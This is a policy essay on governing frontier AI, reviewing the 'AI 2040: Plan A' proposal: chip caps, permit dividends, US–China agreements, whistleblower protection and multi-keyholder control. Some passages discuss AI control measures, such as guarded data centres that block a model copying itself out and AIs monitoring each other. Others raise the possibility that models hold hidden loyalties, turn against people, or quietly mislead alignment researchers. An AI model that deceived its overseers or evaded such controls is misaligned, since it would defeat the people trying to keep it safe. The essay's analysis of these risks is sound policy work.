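Legislators can't restrain a project they don't know about. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Bostrom notes that Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A small committee with security clearance and its own technical staff could see the test results for every frontier model, including internal ones. After the November reports, Representative Greg Casar said the public should hear directly from the employees who were raising the alarm. Private hearings would let the employees give details that might help a rival or a hacker if published.

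#### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are likely to notice a secret model or a hidden loyalty before any inspector does, but many of them own shares that would lose value if they spoke out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said he no longer stood to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in its rival OpenAI.

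Few people will give up that much money. California's AI law already forbids large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it does not replace the shares an employee loses by resigning. A stronger law could cover all staff and contractors, let them keep shares they were about to receive, and give them a government office to contact so they could raise concerns without publishing secrets.

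#### Limits on secret internal models

A law could require a company to tell the regulator about a strong model before its staff use it widely. Registering every experiment would overwhelm officials, so the duty might begin when more than 100 employees use a model or when it starts to lead research projects. Outside evaluators should test the same version that the staff use, since a version with extra safeguards might not show what the internal one can do. The SAFE AI Act would require such tests before internal use.

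#### No one person in charge

No one person should be able to copy a superintelligence's parameters, change its basic instructions or give it a major task. Three of five keyholders might have to approve each of these actions, and the system could send outside auditors a record that no keyholder could erase. Stopping the system should be easier than starting it. For example, any one keyholder could pause it for 48 hours, while a longer halt would need a majority. The keyholders also have to be independent, because a chief executive who could dismiss all five would still control the system.

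## Combining the three policies: the AI 2040 plan as an example

Rules on chips, taxes on AI and limits on who controls AI affect one another. If a government designs each one separately, its tax policy could make its safety policy harder to keep.

### How each policy changes the others

A government that caps AI chips can raise money by auctioning the permits, which taxes compute without the need to count tokens. In the earlier example of a cap at 10 million H100-equivalents, permits at $7,000 a year would raise $70 billion a year, about 29 times as much as a 3% tax on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials can also use chip records to see which companies run their own models, which helps with other taxes.

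A state that depends on AI revenue has a reason not to limit AI, and how strong that reason is depends on the tax. If the revenue comes from AI companies' sales or shares, almost any limit reduces it. If it comes from a permit auction, a tighter limit can increase it. Suppose the government cuts the cap from 10 million chips to 8 million. Revenue grows to $80 billion if the permit price rises to $10,000, but falls to $64 billion if the price rises only to $8,000. A complete halt would end the revenue under any of these taxes.

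Strict chip rules give power to whoever enforces them. That power is more dangerous if the government enforcing the rules also pays most people's income, because citizens who object to how it uses the chips would risk losing the money they live on.

Sharing AI widely spreads power, but it also pushes prices down towards cost and leaves less profit to tax. In RAND's scenarios, the government lost the most revenue when AI was cheap and displaced workers found no new jobs. Permits can recover some of that loss. If anyone can copy the best methods, chips become the scarce resource, and companies will pay for permits even if models earn little profit. Once chips are plentiful too, the permits are worth little and the government needs a consumption tax.

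### What the AI 2040 plan proposes

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the fullest attempt to combine all three policies. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind AI 2027, published it in July 2026. It is a story with policy supplements, and it recommends the policies without predicting that governments will adopt them. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The plan starts from the belief that competing companies won't leave enough time for safety. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to automate its AI research would be, and how much of that lead it would give up to be safer. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article. That leaves one month for safety work that Kokotajlo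 thinks will probably take more than a year.

#### An agreement between rivals

In the plan, the American president proposes joint rules on AI in 2029 and China accepts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, gives two reasons China might accept: it has similar fears about AI moving too fast, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Each government regulates its own companies and monitors the other's, without a global regulator.

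#### Control of the chips

The two governments tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers. They trace older chips through sales records and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other government can inspect. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at under $10 billion, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. The technology would take one or two years to get ready.

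The plan expects to find 98.5% of existing chips, but the missing 1.5% could still matter. If the world's compute doubles every nine months until the end of 2029 and China has a tenth of it, 1.5% of China's share would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Anthropic used in December 2025. However, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with those chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

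#### A rising ceiling on ability

In the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train stronger models up to a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the companies pause at the level of top human experts. Billions of copies of these models then work on alignment. Researchers don't have to trust them fully, because the models run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

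If the alignment work succeeds by about 2040, governments give AI the final say over a few critical powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people still make policy. An AI could then refuse a coup leader's order to launch. If the work hasn't succeeded by then, the pause can continue.

Alexander gives several reasons for not going slower. One is that agreements break down. For example, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 57% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. Going slower would also give hidden projects more time, and better methods would eventually let a computer of the size a university might own train a dangerous model.

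#### Permits that pay a dividend

The plan limits economic growth to one doubling a year by capping the number of chips and robots. The caps are generous enough that production of both can still quadruple each year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes an American limit for 2032 of 80 million robots and chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s, which is 250 times the world's total compute at the end of 2025.

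Governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. A robot permit costs around $200,000, so selling all 80 million in one year would raise $16 trillion, about half of today's American GDP. That is $47,000 per person, close to the $45,000 dividend the review gives for 2032. If permits were permanent and the government sold only the new ones as the cap quadrupled to 80 million, it would raise $12 trillion, or $35,000 per person.

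Americans would need the money, because only 8% of them would still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Alexander gives different figures for the dividend: $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for sharply falling prices.

These amounts assume that American output rises by just over 80% a year from 2033 through 2039, which would make the economy about 60 times as large. The reviewer expects 30–60% a year, which would make it between 6 and 27 times as large. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that growth will reach 50% in 2032, because robots would first have to become reliable, legal and part of how companies work. Slower growth would shrink the dividend but leave more people in work. Inspections and the ceiling on ability would still be possible.

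The dividend also creates a political problem because its value depends on the amount of compute. If it rose eightfold each year from $25,000 in 2033, it would be $200,000 in 2034 and $1.6 million in 2035, so freezing the number of chips for a year would cost each citizen $1.4 million in 2035. Few voters would accept that loss to avoid a danger they couldn't see. The plan partly avoids this problem by limiting AI ability separately from the number of chips, so payments could keep growing during a pause in ability.

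#### Published methods and shared compute

Under the plan, companies have to publish how they train their models, but not the finished parameters, and conversations with customers stay private. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues that outsiders can learn more from training code than from parameters, which people still mostly can't interpret. Publishing parameters would also help criminals more than publishing code would, because removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less compute than training a new model from the code.

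A team member later conceded that most of the training data would stay in a closed database, which outsiders could check only with AI's help. A reader who tests models replied that he would rather have the parameters, because more techniques exist for examining them. The case for publishing methods instead of models therefore depends more on preventing misuse than on making models easier to check.

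Publication would sharply reduce AI companies' profits and their incentive to look for better algorithms. The team wants to weaken that incentive because an algorithm can't be taken back once people know it.

Other countries that accept the rules get data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The AI Futures Project expects slower progress and published methods to let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

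### The odds its authors give

The team puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they did, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still prefers the plan to the alternatives, because he thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn against people.

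If the chance of catastrophe without the plan is 50%, a 10% chance of adopting it lowers the overall risk only to 46.5%. The benefit is much smaller for someone who starts with a lower estimate, and anyone who thought the risk was already below 15% would need a different reason to support the plan. Qubit reports that members of the team put the chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction at 10% to 30%.

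### What critics say

#### Governments could keep the controls and drop the sharing

Plan A relies on governments to use their new powers generously. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that the plan would keep little computing fully private. Companies could use only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to run models for consumers without storing any conversations. A weaker, probabilistic privacy guarantee would cover 100 million H100-equivalents, and up to 100 billion would have no guarantee. Governments could also abandon these promises and keep the monitoring equipment. One reader argued more generally that for every plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical one that doesn't, and that the governments in charge would prefer it.

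A member of the team answered that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and even without its ban on open-weight models. He added that every alternative except a full halt carries a greater risk of surveillance, because under those alternatives fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. In reply to Krier, the team noted that the American government can already take control of companies or block their models.

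The June order against Anthropic supports that last point, but inspectors and shutdown equipment in every data centre would make such action easier and more routine. A legislature could reduce the danger by putting both halves of the plan in one law, under which the power to stop chips would lapse if the government ended the dividend or the private computing. A government willing to ignore the law could still end either one and keep that power, which is why it matters that several countries would hold advanced AI.

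#### A new method might need few chips

Controlling chips does little if someone finds a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this likely and wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Plan A would do nearly the opposite by publishing everything.

Kokotajlo's team replied that the plan does slow the search for better algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether a model was safe. Lukas Finnveden argued that secrecy has another problem, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient method, each could run it without telling the other. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan's forecasts adds that sudden breakthroughs that need much less compute than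 the frontier have been rare.

Past rarity is only moderately reassuring when billions of expert-level AI systems could be doing research. Plan A's companies would keep those systems away from dangerous research, but a secret project wouldn't. One of the plan's outside contributors suggests letting algorithms improve while restricting the chip supply much more tightly, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The tighter limit would also leave fewer permits to sell and probably make the dividend far smaller.

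#### The agreement might collapse

If the agreement fails after several years, the race resumes with far more chips. Kokotajlo thinks companies might then have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they stopped. Tom Davidson compares the extra chips to dry tinder, because they could make an intelligence explosion possible if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented one. The reviewer replies that researchers would also know more about alignment by then, so a faster race would not necessarily be more dangerous.

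The plan proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States and China would place their new data centres where each can destroy the other's, including in countries such as Canada and Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, those data centres would be destroyed, returning both sides to roughly where they started.

The dividend makes that threat less credible. By the mid-2030s, destroying the data centres would also destroy most people's income, so a president would hesitate to do it unless disaster were certain. Presidents would rarely be certain, as is true of any state's leaders deciding whether to sabotage a rival's AI. The critical essay also describes how a country might attack for an unrelated reason, for instance because its own economy depended less on chips than its rival's.

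The essay also criticises the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and shout until they agree. The team says it would welcome a better procedure but that even this one is an improvement on today, which is probably true for small disputes. But two governments that could cripple each other's economies would want to know the rules before signing, so the lack of a procedure makes the agreement less likely and less stable.

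China might not want the agreement. It leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, and may not believe that being some months behind in AI is fatal. A critic quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* expects China to accept equality but never a deal that locks in an American lead. The team replies that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. The best time to sign may therefore be when neither side is sure of winning.

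#### A full halt might be safer

Plan A comes with an alternative, Plan S, that would stop nearly all AI development for an unspecified time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks people who use AI to solve alignment will probably reach wrong answers and push ahead anyway. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt AI development.

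The team prefers Plan A mainly because it thinks a halt would be less stable. Without rapid growth, there would be no large dividend to keep voters in favour of the halt, and a secret project would gain a bigger advantage over rivals that had stopped. The reviewer adds that slowing research tenfold would require intrusive surveillance, since the line between ordinary and forbidden research would be unclear. But one team member has said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

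The choice between a halt and Plan A depends largely on whether expert-level AI can safely help with alignment. A halt gives up the best research assistants available if it can, but if the AI would quietly mislead researchers, the extra decade in Plan A mostly gives it more opportunities to do so.

#### Superintelligence may be further away

The plan would be a very expensive mistake if superintelligence were not coming. Vitalik Buterin says he would oppose it if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to supporting it if he were sure superintelligence was due in 2030. He is sure of neither, so he proposes that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. Thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep such an agreement, since people have ignored many earlier alarms about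 AI. Writing the triggers into law would help, though events that severe might come too late for a slowdown to be useful.

### What to do now and what to leave until later

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The United States could therefore start without a treaty, although a strict American limit could not last long if China kept advancing.

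| Measure | When to start | Whether a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and protection for whistleblowers | Now | Yes, by repealing the law |
| Equipment for checking what data centres do | Now, because development takes one to two years | Yes, before it becomes compulsory |
| Limit on the share of compute used for research | Now, at a mild level | Yes |
| Auctioned chip permits and a dividend | After a trigger | The permits, yes; the dividend only at great political cost |
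| Joint ceiling on ability | After a trigger and an agreement with China | Yes, but the first country to leave gains an advantage |
| Publishing all training methods | Once inspectors can find most secret projects | No |
| Giving AI the final say over weapons | Only after strong evidence that alignment works | Probably not |

The limit on research is the least familiar of the early measures. Kokotajlo's example would reserve 80% of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20% for research and development. Under that split, OpenAI would have had about 350,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. Companies would try to pass off research as serving customers, so regulators would need the checking equipment to enforce the rule. But even a rough limit would slow AI's work on its own successors while letting everyone keep using chatbots.

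Permits can wait because a government can cap chips quickly once it has a registry. The reviewer would also leave robots out of the first agreement with China. A cap on robots per person would erode China's lead, while a cap based on existing numbers would lock it in. The two governments might also spend years arguing over what counts as a robot. A dividend needs more preparation than its place in the table suggests, because officials must know whom to pay and how before millions of people lose their wages.

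Publishing training methods deserves more caution than the plan gives it. It would help small companies and outside researchers, but it would help a hidden laboratory just as much, and no later government could reverse it. Companies could immediately publish their safety tests and the values they train into models, then release their training methods once inspectors have shown that they can find hidden chips.
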